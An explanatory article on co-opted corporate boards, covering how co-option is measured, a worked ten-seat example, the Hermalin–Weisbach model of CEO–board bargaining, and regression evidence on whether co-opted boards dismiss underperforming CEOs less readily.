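# Co-opted boards: directors appointed during the chief executive's tenure

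## What is a co-opted board, and how is co-option measured?

A co-opted board is a company board on which many of the directors joined after the current chief executive officer (CEO) took office. The idea comes from research on corporate governance, the study of how a company's owners keep control over the people who run it. A company whose shares trade on a stock exchange may have hundreds of thousands of owners, few of whom could run the business or would want to, so they elect a board of directors to act for them. The board hires the CEO, sets the CEO's pay, monitors the company's results, gives advice, votes on large decisions and can dismiss the CEO. A CEO who helps choose new directors is therefore helping to choose his or her own supervisors, and the longer the CEO stays, the more of those supervisors there will be.

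In finance research, a co-opted director is one who joined the board after the current CEO took office, regardless of who proposed them, and co-option is the fraction of the board made up of such directors. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) gave the term this meaning, and most later work follows it. In British usage, a board "co-opts" a director when its sitting members fill an empty seat themselves, without waiting for the shareholders' next vote.

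### How directors reach the board

Most boards of US public companies have eight to twelve members and do much of their work in three or four committees, according to *Board Practices and Composition* (2025), a survey by The Conference Board, a business research group. The nominating committee draws up the list of candidates for director. The company sends shareholders this list in its proxy statement, so called because most shareholders vote by proxy instead of attending the annual meeting. The list usually has exactly as many names as there are seats, so a shareholder can refuse to support a candidate but has nobody else to vote for.

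Candidates on the company's list hardly ever lose. The *2025 US Governance Post Season Review* (2025) puts overall support for directors in US company elections at 97.8% in the first half of 2025. A real contest arises only in a "proxy fight", when a dissident shareholder, often an activist fund that has bought a stake to press for change, puts up its own candidates and campaigns for them. Directors are therefore mostly chosen before the vote, when the committee settles the list. Coles and colleagues hold that CEOs at least approve that list, even though stock-exchange rules now keep them off the committee.

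Studies of co-opted boards often use turnover-performance sensitivity, which is how much a CEO's chance of dismissal rises when the company's results are poor. In an invented example, a CEO runs a 2% risk of dismissal in a year when the shares beat the market and an 8% risk in a year when they fall far behind it. If another board dismisses its CEOs at a rate of 3% whatever the shares do, its turnover-performance sensitivity is zero, even though it sometimes fires them.

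Pay-performance sensitivity, which finance researchers also call delta, is the number of dollars by which the CEO's wealth changes when the share price moves by 1%. It counts all the CEO's shares and options, so someone with a modest salary and a large shareholding can have a high delta. In Coles and colleagues' sample, the average delta was $789,000 and the median was $250,000, because a minority of CEOs with very large holdings pull the average up. The study finds that when more of the board is co-opted, CEO turnover is less sensitive to performance and CEO pay is higher, with no matching rise in delta.

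### Independence, and what it leaves out

An independent director does not work for the company and has no business or family ties to it. Researchers divide the other directors into inside and gray directors. Inside directors are employees, including the CEO. Gray directors are outsiders with a connection to the company, such as its lawyer, a supplier or a relative of an executive. Stock-exchange listing rules have their own detailed tests for independence, based on the same idea that someone who earns income from the company or is related to its managers will find it hard to oppose them.

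For decades, researchers and investors took the share of independent directors as the standard sign that a board would monitor the CEO. Coles and colleagues describe the evidence linking board independence to company performance as mixed and weak. They suggest this is because the definition of independence covers jobs, contracts and kinship, but not whether a director owes the seat to the CEO. The investor Carl Icahn complained more bluntly in 2005 of "cronies appointed by the very CEOs they're supposed to be watching".

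Pokharel (2015), in *Co-Opted Boards (Digest Summary)*, a summary for investment professionals, asks how directors appointed during the chief executive's tenure can still count as independent. They can because the definition of independence lists certain ties, and owing the chief executive a board seat is not one of them. The definition could be amended, but it is hard to see how a rule would establish that a director feels grateful. Coles and colleagues took the more practical approach of looking at whether directors were appointed before or after the chief executive took office.

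### The measures

Their main measure is a simple fraction:

Co-option = number of co-opted directors ÷ board size

Co-option runs from 0, when every director was there before the CEO took over, to 1. The CEO normally has a seat, which counts in the board size, so Co-option on a ten-member board cannot exceed 0.9 if the CEO was already a director before getting the job.

A director who arrived last month probably carries less weight than one who has worked beside the CEO for eight years. Tenure-Weighted Co-option allows for this by counting years of service where the first measure counts heads:

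Tenure-Weighted Co-option = Σ (Tenureᵢ × Dᵢ) ÷ Σ Tenureᵢ

Here Tenureᵢ is the number of years director i has served on the board, Dᵢ is 1 if that director is co-opted and 0 if not, and both sums run over the whole board. Coles and colleagues give two reasons for the weighting: co-opted directors gain influence as they serve, and they may also grow closer to the CEO. In support of the second, they quote the governance campaigner Nell Minow, who said that directors find it harder to press a CEO the longer they have been on a board. Her remark fits the formula a little awkwardly, because it also applies to directors who joined before the CEO, and their long service lowers the score.

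Both measures tend to rise the longer a CEO stays, simply because directors retire and the company replaces them. A critic could say that Co-option is only a roundabout way of recording how long the CEO has been in the job. Residual Co-option is the answer to that. Coles and colleagues fit a line through all their observations that gives the Co-option to expect at each length of CEO tenure, and keep the gap between the actual figure and the line:

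Residual Co-option = actual Co-option − Co-option predicted from CEO tenure

A positive residual means the CEO has more co-opted directors than is usual for that length of tenure, and a negative residual means fewer. A residual version of the tenure-weighted measure is built in the same way.

The last two measures combine the joining date with the conventional test of independence:

Co-opted Independence = independent directors who joined after the CEO took office ÷ board size

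Non-Co-opted Independence = independent directors who joined before the CEO took office ÷ board size

Co-opted Independence and Non-Co-opted Independence add up to conventional Independence. Co-opted Independence plus the share of directors who are co-opted but not independent equals Co-option. Coles and colleagues would replace the conventional measure with Non-Co-opted Independence, because they view the directors it counts as having neither ties to the company nor an obligation to the CEO. These directors include the independent directors who chose the CEO.

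### A board of ten

A hypothetical board has ten directors. Five joined after the CEO took office and have served 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 years; four of them are independent. The other five joined earlier and have served 7, 9, 10, 13 and 16 years. Three of these are independent, one is the CEO, who was a director before becoming CEO, and one has some other tie to the company.

Co-option is 5/10, or 0.5, and Independence is 7/10, so by the usual standard the board has a clear independent majority. But only three of the seven independent directors joined before the CEO took office, so Non-Co-opted Independence is 3/10, or 0.3, well short of a majority. Tenure-weighted co-option is about 0.21, lower than the unweighted figure, because the co-opted directors account for only 15 of the board's 70 combined years of service.

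Calculating Residual Co-option requires the CEO's tenure and the fitted line. The dates put the CEO's tenure between five and seven years, so this example uses six. We can roughly reconstruct the line from the summary figures that Coles and colleagues publish. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.32 for Co-option and 0.22 for Residual Co-option, which means that CEO tenure accounts for about half of the variance in Co-option. Tenure averages 8.1 years with a standard deviation of 7.1. From these figures, the line should pass through 0.47 at 8.1 years and rise by about 0.03 a year. At six years it is about 0.40, so the ten-seat board, with a Co-option of 0.5, has a Residual Co-option of about 0.1.

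A straight line is a crude fit for co-option, a fraction that must start at zero and cannot exceed one. The line is near 0.2 at zero years of tenure, but a CEO on the first day in office has co-opted nobody. Every new CEO therefore starts with a residual of around −0.2, as if the board had unusually few of the CEO's appointees, although no other value was possible.

| Measure | Ten-seat board | Average in the 2014 sample |
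|---|---|---|
| Co-option | 5/10 = 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Tenure-Weighted Co-option | 15/70 ≈ 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Residual Co-option | about 0.1 | 0.00 |
| Co-opted Independence | 4/10 = 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Non-Co-opted Independence | 3/10 = 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Independence | 7/10 = 0.70 | 0.69 |

### What the averages look like

The averages in the table are for companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small US listed companies, from 1996 to 2010. Coles and colleagues left out companies incorporated abroad and had Co-option figures for 18,196 company-years (one company in one year). The average board had 9.6 members. Average company sales were $5.3 billion, and the median was $1.5 billion.

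On the average board, 69% of the directors were independent and 47% had joined under the current CEO. Co-opted independent directors held 35% of the seats and independent directors who predated the CEO held 34%, so about half of the independent directors, who are conventionally counted as monitors, were co-opted.

Co-option also varies far more from board to board than independence does, with a standard deviation of 0.32 against 0.17, and the correlation between the two is close to zero (−0.07). Two boards with the same share of independent directors can therefore differ greatly in how many of their directors were appointed before the CEO took office. When Coles and colleagues sort boards by how long the CEO has served, independence stays at around 69% while co-option rises, as co-opted independent directors gradually replace those who came before the CEO.

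Measuring co-option accurately depends on identifying every director. The database that Coles and colleagues used had two sets of director identification numbers, each missing for about a quarter of the records. They combined the two sets and ended with 220,963 director-years. Using only one set would have left 195,547 or 170,068, omitting directors from boards and distorting the co-option ratios.

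"Co-opted Boards" treats the directors listed at the annual meeting as the board for that year. If the company meets in March and the CEO leaves in August, the board elected that March made the decision, so its Co-option is used. If the CEO leaves in February, the board elected the previous March made the decision, and its Co-option is used instead. Without this rule, a study could match a dismissal with a board that had no part in it.

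The average share of co-opted directors may still be near one half. In *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), the finance researchers Miah, Hasan and Mollah describe their study of US companies from 2012 to 2022. They put co-opted directors at "about half of the board" and write that the number of such directors has been rising since 2002. They give only this round figure, with no breakdown. If it is right, the average has moved little from the earlier 0.47, despite the rules that took CEOs off nominating committees. Naveen's web page *Data* (2014, since updated) provides co-option figures for individual companies from 1996 to 2022.

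Those rules did make an older measure useless. Shivdasani and Yermack (1999) classed a CEO as "involved" in picking directors if the CEO sat on the nominating committee or the company had no such committee. Coles and colleagues find that 54% of companies met that description in 1998 and 1.9% in 2010. Across the whole period, the older measure's correlation with Co-option is only 0.11. A CEO can give up the committee seat and still see the board fill with directors who joined during his or her tenure, and Co-option still captures this because it is based on joining dates.

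### Where the joining date misleads

A director's appointment date is a proxy for the chief executive's influence over that director, and sometimes a poor one. For example, the electric-car maker Tesla names nine directors for its 2026 annual meeting. One is Elon Musk, who became chief executive in 2008. His brother Kimbal had joined the board in 2004 and Ira Ehrenpreis, a venture capitalist, in 2007. The other six joined later: Robyn Denholm in 2014, followed by James Murdoch, Kathleen Wilson-Thompson, Joe Gebbia, JB Straubel and Jack Hartung. Co-option is therefore 6/9, or 0.67, and Musk's brother is one of the three directors not counted as co-opted.

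The rough line above predicts a Co-option of almost 0.8 for a CEO with nearly eighteen years in office, so by Residual Co-option Tesla's board is less co-opted than most. Counting the CEO's brother as co-opted raises the board's Co-option to 7/9 and nearly eliminates the difference. Tenure-weighting makes the problem worse, because the brother's more than twenty years of service then count against co-option.

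Non-Co-opted Independence handles this case properly. Kimbal Musk fails the family test, so he is not an independent director and is left out of the numerator regardless of when he joined. Of the three directors who joined before the CEO took office, only Ehrenpreis can count, so the measure is at most 1/9, or 0.11, about a third of the average in the 2014 sample. It is the better single measure for a board that includes relatives or old business partners.

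Co-option and other measures based on joining dates also treat some directors the CEO opposed as co-opted. If an activist fund wins a proxy fight and puts its own nominee on the board against the CEO's wishes, that nominee may well be the director most suspicious of the CEO. But the nominee joined after the CEO took office, and so counts as a co-opted independent director, just like one the CEO recruited. Coles and colleagues acknowledge that CEOs have much less influence over such seats, and point out that these contests are relatively few.

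Neither mistake is likely to create a false finding, because both shrink the measured difference between the two groups. Hostile nominees make the co-opted directors look tougher as a group than they are, and loyal relatives make the early directors look softer.

The starting date is more troublesome. The count begins when the CEO gets the title, but some people have power over the board before that. Elon Musk became chairman of Tesla's board in 2004, four years before he became chief executive. Ehrenpreis joined the board during those four years, so he doesn't count as co-opted even though Musk was already chairman. Something similar can happen when a company promotes its chairman or a powerful founder to CEO.

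The count also starts again from zero with every new CEO. If the head of the ten-seat company retires and an outsider takes over, all nine remaining directors will have joined before the new CEO, so co-option falls from 0.5 to 0. The independent directors whom the old CEO brought in now count as non-co-opted. That is reasonable if the new CEO doesn't know them, but much less so if the old CEO picked the successor and stays on as chairman.

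## How does a sitting CEO come to shape the board?

A new CEO starts with a Co-option of zero, which rises as the company replaces departing directors. For *CEO-Board Dynamics*, Graham, Kim and Leary (2019) collected the names of officers and directors at companies listed on the New York and American stock exchanges from 1918 to 2011. At companies that had promoted an insider to CEO, an average of 0.81 independent directors joined the board and 0.75 left in an ordinary year. At that rate, about four new independent directors join in five years, a large share of a board of ten, without anyone having to push out an old one.

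Boards change fastest in the year a new CEO takes over. Companies that promoted an insider took on about 3.5 new directors that year, roughly a third of the board, and lost about as many. One of the new directors is usually the new CEO. The others may count as co-opted if they joined after the new CEO took office, although the outgoing CEO or the old board may well have picked them.

### From vacancy to ballot

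Sitting directors, search firms, large shareholders and the CEO can all suggest candidates. The nominating committee interviews the most promising ones and recommends its choices to the board, along with the sitting directors it wants to keep. Since shareholders almost always elect everyone on the list, a CEO who wants a say over new directors needs to have it before the list is final.

Older accounts describe boards that were close to the CEO to begin with. Myles Mace interviewed executives and directors for *Directors: Myth and Reality* (1971). He thought that directors mainly gave advice and acted in a crisis, and that any discipline they provided came largely from CEOs' knowledge that they would have to appear now and then before a board "made up largely of their peers". Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach discuss his book in their survey of research on boards, *The Role of Boards of Directors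 in Corporate Governance* (2008). They also cite evidence that CEO dismissals have become more common since the early 1970s, so boards may have become tougher.

In *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, Shivdasani and Yermack (1999) found that companies whose CEO was involved in choosing directors, by their committee-based measure, appointed fewer independent directors and more gray directors with conflicts of interest. When these companies did appoint an independent director, their share price reacted less favourably than at other companies. In a 1998 working paper, they also reported that these independent appointees were more likely to sit on many other boards, which leaves less time for each.

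The share-price result is more interesting because the directors all pass the usual test of independence. Investors still seem to have valued them differently depending on who helped choose them. But companies that let the CEO choose directors may differ in other ways, and investors may have been reacting to those differences.

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq proposed new listing rules in 2002, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved in November 2003. The rules require a majority of independent directors and keep executives off key committees, including the nominating committee. Boards did become more independent on paper, with the average share of independent directors in Graham and colleagues' sample rising from around 60% in the mid-1990s to 75% by 2011.

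A CEO can still influence nominations without sitting on the nominating committee, by suggesting a name, meeting the finalists or remarking that one of them would be hard to work with. Coles and colleagues accept that the rules greatly reduced the CEO's direct influence, but still expect some influence to remain. The rules also required companies with too few independent directors to appoint more of them. Because these appointments took place under the sitting CEO, they increased co-option along with independence, a side effect that researchers later used as a natural experiment.

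### Why an appointee might go easy on the CEO

Directors who join the board under a CEO might monitor that CEO less closely for several reasons, which vary by director.

The simplest way is for CEOs to choose people who already think as they do. Coles and colleagues cite Hwang and Kim (2009), who suggest that CEOs favour candidates with similar views or shared social ties, and Finkelstein and Hambrick (1989), who write of "sympathetic" new directors. Such a director can vote for a doubtful acquisition without any pressure, believing it a good idea. Protecting directors from retaliation would not change that vote, because the director was not voting out of fear.

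Gratitude can also make a director reluctant to oppose the CEO. A board seat brings pay, standing and contacts, and a director who owes these to the CEO may feel that voting for dismissal would be a betrayal. Like-mindedness and gratitude both require the CEO to have had a real part in the appointment, so neither should affect a director whom an activist fund forced onto the board.

Directors who want to be renominated have a reason not to annoy anyone with influence over next year's list. In Warther's (1998) model, as described by Adams and colleagues, each director privately receives some evidence about the CEO's ability, and a director who reveals bad news but turns out to be in the minority risks losing the seat. Directors who all have doubts may therefore stay silent, each thinking the others are content. But this fear should affect directors who were on the board before the CEO as well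 as those who joined later, so it cannot by itself explain why co-opted directors would monitor less than their colleagues.

Directors share responsibility for the board's past decisions. Someone who voted for a merger three years ago may be slow to call it a mistake because they would be partly to blame. This reluctance should grow the longer a director serves alongside the CEO. It should also be strong among the directors who hired the CEO, since dismissal would mean admitting that they chose badly. Yet Coles and colleagues find that independent directors who predate the CEO are associated with stronger monitoring, which is the opposite of what we would expect if shared responsibility were the main influence.

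That leaves like-mindedness and gratitude as the likelier explanations for any difference between directors who joined before the CEO took office and directors who joined after. A more benign possibility is also that directors knowingly let a CEO have a friendlier board because the CEO has earned it.

### The Hermalin–Weisbach model

Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, modeled how boards can monitor effectively when the CEO helps choose them. In their model, the CEO and the existing directors negotiate over who fills vacancies. The CEO's bargaining power comes from being seen as better than potential replacements. The notation below follows Hermalin and Weisbach (2017), *Assessing Managerial Ability*, which restates the model.

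"Ability" in the model means the profit that the company can expect under a given CEO. Nobody knows it exactly, including the CEO. The scale is set so that a replacement has an expected ability of 0, and a CEO with an expected ability of 1 is therefore better than the likely alternative. Events then happen in this order:

1. A new CEO starts work, with an expected ability of 0.
2. The first earnings come in. The board revises its estimate of the CEO's ability and may dismiss the CEO.
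3. The board and a CEO it wants to keep bargain over who will fill the vacant seats, and over pay. If they cannot agree, the CEO leaves and the board hires a replacement.
4. The new board decides how hard to monitor. The model expresses effort as p, the probability that the board obtains a private piece of evidence about the CEO's ability.
5. If the board obtains the evidence, it revises its estimate again, and keeps or replaces the CEO.
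6. The second earnings come in. On average they equal the ability of whoever is then in charge.

The board revises its estimate by taking a weighted average:

New estimate = (τ × old estimate + κ × new evidence) ÷ (τ + κ)

Here τ is the precision (one divided by the variance) of the old estimate, and κ is the precision of the new evidence. A board that has watched a CEO for years has a large τ, so one more result hardly changes its estimate.

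The CEO cares about pay and about b, the private value of power and prestige, which the CEO receives only if still in office at the end. The directors care about the company's earnings after paying the CEO, minus their own cost of monitoring, ℓ × d(p), where d(p) rises more and more steeply with monitoring effort. The term ℓ measures the board's lack of independence, meaning how much its members dislike monitoring the CEO. Coles and colleagues suggest that Co-option can be read as a measure of this dislike across the whole board.

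### What monitoring is worth

Monitoring has value in the model because it lets the board change its mind. A board that learns nothing new keeps any CEO whose expected ability is above 0. A board that obtains the evidence can drop the CEO if the revised estimate falls below 0. If m is the current estimate and σ is the standard deviation of the revised estimate, as seen before the evidence arrives, then

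Value with monitoring = m × Φ(m/σ) + σ × φ(m/σ)

where Φ and φ are the distribution and density functions of the standard normal (bell-shaped) curve. For a CEO with m of 0 or more, subtracting m gives the value of the option to replace.

Suppose σ is 1. If the CEO's expected ability is 0, the evidence is bad half the time, and the board switches to a replacement worth 0. Otherwise it keeps a CEO whose revised estimate averages about 0.8, so the option is worth half of that, or 0.40. If the CEO's expected ability is 1, the board dismisses the CEO only 16% of the time, and the company gains about 0.53 on average when it does, so the option is worth 0.08.

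The table also uses ℓ = 0.4 and d(p) = −ln(1 − p) − p, a convenient function that meets the model's conditions, to show how this changes the board's effort. The directors increase their monitoring until the burden of a little more effort equals its benefit, which here means that p equals the option's value divided by the sum of that value and ℓ.

| Expected ability of the CEO | Chance that the evidence leads to dismissal | Value with monitoring | Value of the option to replace | Chance that the board obtains the evidence |
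|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.70 | 0.20 | 33% |
| 1 | 16% | 1.08 | 0.08 | 17% |
| 2 | 2% | 2.01 | 0.01 | 2% |

A proven CEO is safer because the board is less likely to look and, if it does, less likely to find anything that would change its mind. Multiplying the two chances gives a 25% risk of dismissal at this stage for a CEO with an expected ability of 0, and under 3% for a CEO with an expected ability of 1. Nothing improper has happened, since the same directors, with the same dislike of monitoring, have decided that the second CEO is less worth checking.

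The table keeps σ at 1, which understates the difference. A CEO who has proved able has a track record, so further evidence changes the estimate less. Suppose the variance of a new CEO's ability is 2 and each piece of evidence has an error variance of 2, so σ is 1 for a new CEO. A first-year result of 2 then raises the estimate to 1 and lowers σ to 0.58. The option to replace this CEO is worth about 0.01.

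The same effect works against a CEO with a middling record. If the estimate is 0 after the first year, the incumbent's option value is 0.23, against 0.40 for an unknown replacement. Hermalin and Weisbach show that the board will dismiss some CEOs whose expected ability is slightly higher than a replacement's, because the replacement might turn out to be much better and the board can dismiss a bad one later.

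### Why directors give up seats before money

This affects the bargaining in step 3. The CEO with an expected ability of 1 wants more pay and less monitoring, and the board wants to keep the CEO. In the model, they reach the agreement that maximises the product of their gains relative to parting ways.

In the example with b set at 0.25, the CEO and the directors agree on new members who raise ℓ from 0.4 to about 0.76, which lowers the chance that the board obtains the evidence from 17% to 10%. The original directors value their loss from this change at 0.0015, while the CEO gains 0.0029 from being less likely to lose the job. Giving the CEO the same gain through a pay rise would have cost the directors the full 0.0029, so they lose less by agreeing to a friendlier board.

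Adams and colleagues explain why a successful CEO finds it easier, at least at first, to win a friendlier board than a bigger salary. The board thinks its current level of vigilance is about right, so it loses very little by becoming slightly less vigilant, whereas every extra dollar of pay costs a dollar.

The agreement is efficient for the CEO and directors who negotiated it, but shareholders lose more from it than the directors do. In the example, the drop in monitoring reduces expected earnings by 0.0062. The directors are barely affected because they also save effort worth 0.0047. Shareholders do no monitoring, so they save no effort. They get back about 0.0022 because the CEO accepts slightly lower pay in return for the safer job, which leaves them about 0.004 worse off.

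Tougher monitoring also costs shareholders money. In a simpler model, Hermalin and Weisbach assume that a dismissed CEO suffers a loss, through lost status or the cost of moving. A candidate who expects close scrutiny will demand higher pay to make up for the risk. Shareholders may then prefer a board that monitors the CEO less closely, even though better information would improve their decisions.

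The model also helps explain why independent boards are not clearly linked to better company performance. Hermalin and Weisbach (2003), in *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, surveyed the existing research and found that board composition was related to decisions about replacing and paying the CEO, but not to company performance. If good CEOs bargain for friendly boards, then some companies have friendly boards because they are doing well. Comparing their profits with those of companies with independent boards will hide whatever harm the friendly boards do.

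### Ninety years of boards

The model predicts that board independence will fall after good results and over a CEO's time in office, and rise when a new CEO arrives. Early tests compared different companies at the same time. Boone and colleagues (2007) found that longer-serving CEOs had less independent boards, while Baker and Gompers (2003) found no significant relation. But companies with insider-heavy boards may keep their CEOs longer, which would also link long tenure to less independent boards. To test the model, a study has to follow the same company through several CEOs.

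Graham and colleagues studied 87,734 company-years and more than 10,000 changes of CEO. Most of the figures here come from their 2019 working paper. The published article, Graham, Kim and Leary (2020), uses data from 1920 to 2011 and reports the same main findings. They counted directors as independent if they had never been officers of the company and did not share the CEO's surname. The old investors' manuals they relied on do not record business ties, so a company's lawyer or banker was counted as independent.

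The estimated relation between a CEO's tenure and board independence depends heavily on the method. In the data for 1996 to 2011, a comparison across companies suggests that board independence is 0.32 percentage points lower for each extra year the CEO has served. When each company is compared only with itself, the relation disappears in those years, but over the full period it remains, though small. *CEO Power and Board Dynamics*, Graham's summary of an earlier version of the study, reports a fall of 0.15 percentage points a year, and the 2019 estimates are nearly the same. One seat on a ten-member board is ten percentage points, so at this pace a CEO would take around 70 years to replace one independent director with one who is not.

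The rise at the start is small too, at 0.58 percentage points in the year a company promotes an insider. A change of strategy could cause both the change of CEO and the change in the board, so Graham and colleagues separately examined 96 cases in which an insider took over after the old CEO had died or become seriously ill. Independence rose by 1.62 percentage points in the year of the change, although with so few cases the estimate is only weakly significant.

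The pattern of the decline fits the model better than its size does. Independence falls under CEOs whose early results beat their industry's, and hardly falls under the others. If return on assets over three years is one standard deviation better than the industry's, independence falls by a further 0.21 percentage points a year. An industry-wide boom brings no such fall. This is evidence that boards are responding to what they learn about the CEO's ability, because a CEO who had simply captured the board could presumably take advantage of an industry boom too.

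After 2002, the link between CEO tenure and board independence disappears. The listing rules had set a minimum level of independence, so it had less room to fall. Graham and colleagues find that long-serving CEOs also became more likely to be made chair, which may be another way for them to gain influence over the board.

The slow fall in independence is a minimum estimate of how much a board softens, and the true figure could be much larger. The ℓ in the model stands for how directors behave, whereas Graham and colleagues measure what jobs and surnames they have. A CEO who replaces a sceptical independent director with a friendly one weakens the board without changing its measured independence. Coles and colleagues' figures fit this pattern, since co-option rises with tenure while independence stays flat.

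### What the model does not explain

Board independence changes far less than constant bargaining would suggest. Graham and colleagues find that the independence of a company's board when it first appears in their data is the best predictor of its independence decades later, and accounts for 38% of the differences between companies after ten years and 28% after twenty. Of the companies with boards in the least independent quarter, 58.5% are still in that quarter ten years later. Some persistence is compatible with Hermalin and Weisbach's model, since a strong CEO leaves a weak board to the successor, who then has an easier time bargaining, but they did not work out how much persistence to expect.

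The timing is also odd, because boards should learn most about a CEO in the first few years, yet on average independence stays flat for the first eight. Graham and colleagues point out that monitoring is also most valuable while the board still knows little about the CEO, so directors may be unwilling to reduce it early. This is a reasonable explanation, but it makes the prediction about timing hard to test.

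When a company hires a CEO from outside, board independence falls by 2.8 percentage points in the year of the appointment, almost five times the rise that follows an internal promotion, and takes about six years to recover most of the loss. The model predicts that independence should rise, because little is known about how well an outsider fits the company. Graham and colleagues think that an outsider's need for advice from people who know the business outweighs the case for monitoring. The model leaves out directors' role as advisers.

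The most troubling evidence comes from the stock market. If CEOs gain power by being better than any likely replacement, the share price should fall when a powerful one leaves. Graham and colleagues examined 336 cases between 1950 and 2011 in which a CEO died or left because of ill health, and measured the company's share-price return relative to the market over the five days around the announcement. Investors did not react significantly to the loss of less powerful CEOs, but the return was 2.7 to 3.1 percentage points higher when the CEO had served a long time, chaired the board or founded the company. Investors apparently thought these companies were better off without these CEOs, and that the board would not have replaced them by itself.

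Graham and colleagues mention other explanations. A powerful CEO may have been due large future rewards, agreed long before for good reasons, and the death returns that money to shareholders. Among the 151 sudden deaths, which investors could not have anticipated, the effect of the CEO also chairing the board was smaller and not statistically significant. They also cite Salas (2010), who found that share prices rose on the deaths of older, long-serving and founding CEOs only where the company had done badly in the preceding years, which means the board had kept the CEO despite poor results.

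## Are CEOs with co-opted boards fired less often for poor results?

If directors go easier on the CEO who was in office when they joined, co-opted boards should be less likely to replace a CEO when the company does badly. Coles and colleagues' finding that CEO turnover is less sensitive to performance on more co-opted boards fits this expectation. But it does not mean that co-opted boards dismiss fewer CEOs overall, and the same estimates suggest that they dismiss more.

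### The regression

Logistic regression estimates how the chance of a yes-or-no event changes with other quantities. The event here is the forced departure of a company's CEO in a given year. The method works with odds, which are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance gives odds of 0.25. Without the control variables, the equation is:

ln(odds of forced departure) = α₀ + α₁ × Co-option × Return + α₂ × Return + α₃ × Co-option

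Return is the company's stock return, including dividends, minus the stock market's return. It covers the year up to the departure if the CEO leaves, and the previous fiscal year otherwise. CEOs are more likely to lose their jobs after poor returns, so α₂ should be negative. The product of Co-option and Return allows that effect to vary with co-option. If co-opted boards react less to poor returns, α₁ will be positive and offset part of α₂.

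The regression's control variables include board independence, board size, company size, the CEO's tenure and shareholding, and whether the CEO also chairs the board. It also has fixed effects, which are separate intercepts for each company and each year. A company's intercept accounts for anything about it that stays constant, such as a tendency to keep CEOs for decades, so the estimates come from comparing different years at the same company.

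Using 2,152 company-years, Coles and colleagues estimate α₂ at −2.153 and α₁ at 2.021. Both have the expected sign and are statistically significant at the 1% level.

### What a bad year does

Combining these two numbers, the effect of returns on the log odds of dismissal is −2.153 + 2.021 × Co-option. If none of the directors are co-opted, trailing the market by 30 percentage points multiplies the odds of dismissal by e^(0.3 × 2.153), or about 1.91. At the sample's average Co-option of 0.47, the net coefficient is −1.203 and the odds rise by a factor of 1.43. On a fully co-opted board, the net coefficient is −0.132 and the factor is only 1.04. If the CEO's risk of dismissal would otherwise have been 2.5%, the bad year raises it to 4.7% with no co-opted directors, 3.5% at average Co-option and 2.6% on a fully co-opted board.

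The example assumes that returns entered the regression as fractions, with 30 points as 0.30. Entering 30 instead would multiply the odds by about 10²⁸, which makes no sense.

Coles and colleagues report the proportional change in a CEO's chance of dismissal when the return rises by 100 percentage points. At the average Co-option this sensitivity is −1.331, so a return 10 points lower raises the chance of dismissal by about 13%, for example from 2.5% to 2.8%. When Co-option is one standard deviation higher, the sensitivity shrinks by almost two-thirds to −0.476. For a fully co-opted board it is −0.092, so the chance of dismissal barely changes with the return.

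The result holds in most of the alternative tests. Tenure-Weighted Co-option gives a slightly larger coefficient on the product with returns, 2.304. When independence, board size and other governance variables can also alter the effect of returns, the coefficient for Co-option falls to 1.610 but stays significant, and independence does not detectably change that effect. Poor returns raise the chance of dismissal less where co-opted directors hold more seats, even if those directors are independent, and more where independent directors who joined before the CEO took office hold more seats.

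The evidence is weakest for Residual Co-option, the measure that best separates co-option from tenure, because it removes the co-option expected from the length of the CEO's tenure. Its coefficient is 1.558 and is significant only at the 10% level. When the effect of returns can also vary with the other governance variables, the coefficient is no longer significant (p = 0.195). If co-option made no difference, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about one time in five. Coles and colleagues point out that the estimated difference between the most and least co-opted boards is still large. That is a reasonable defence, since even a real effect is hard to detect with so few dismissals.

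### Comparing a company with itself

Forced departures occur in only 2.5% of company-years, or about 470 times in the sample. A company that never had one has no dismissal year to compare with its other years, so it drops out of a regression with company intercepts. This is the main reason only 2,152 of nearly 19,000 company-years remain. The loss matters because a board that would never dismiss its CEO is the clearest case of a captured board.

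Coles and colleagues therefore reran the regressions with an intercept for each industry instead of each company, which keeps these companies in, and got very similar results. This largely settles the worry about missing companies, although industry intercepts don't control for lasting differences between companies in the same industry.

The coefficient on Co-option itself, α₃, is harder to explain. It is 3.817 and highly significant, so CEOs with more co-opted boards are *more* likely to leave when returns match the market's. The table shows how large this effect is, assuming that a CEO with no co-opted directors has a 1% risk of leaving in such a year.

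| Co-option | Risk when shares match the market | Risk when shares trail by 30 points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.9% | 1.91 |
| 0.47 | 5.7% | 8.0% | 1.43 |
| 1 | 31% | 32% | 1.04 |

Boards do not dismiss a third of their CEOs every year, so the bottom row cannot describe real boards. But at any realistic return, more co-option still goes with higher odds of dismissal. It would go with lower odds only if the shares trailed the market by more than 189 percentage points (3.817 ÷ 2.021). Shares cannot lose more than 100%, so the market would also have to nearly double.

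The table also shows that "less sensitive" is true only in proportional terms. A bad year raises the CEO's risk by a smaller proportion at a Co-option of 0.47 than at 0, but by more percentage points (2.3 instead of 0.9).

Across companies, boards dismiss CEOs less often later in their tenure. Co-option rises over a CEO's time in office, so the opposite pattern could have made α₃ positive. *Performance-induced CEO turnover* (Jenter and Lewellen 2020, published in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2021) uses press reports and the CEO's age to identify forced departures. Their annual rate falls from 4.6% in a CEO's second year to 3.3% in the seventh and eighth years, and to 1.0% from the seventeenth year on.

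Within one company, though, a dismissal always comes at the end of a tenure. Suppose that Co-option starts at 0 under a new CEO and rises by 0.1 a year. The board dismisses the CEO in the sixth year, and the successor serves six years with Co-option rising the same way. Co-option is 0.5 in the year of the dismissal and averages 0.23 in the other eleven years. The regression would link dismissal to high Co-option even if the board had dismissed the CEO at random.

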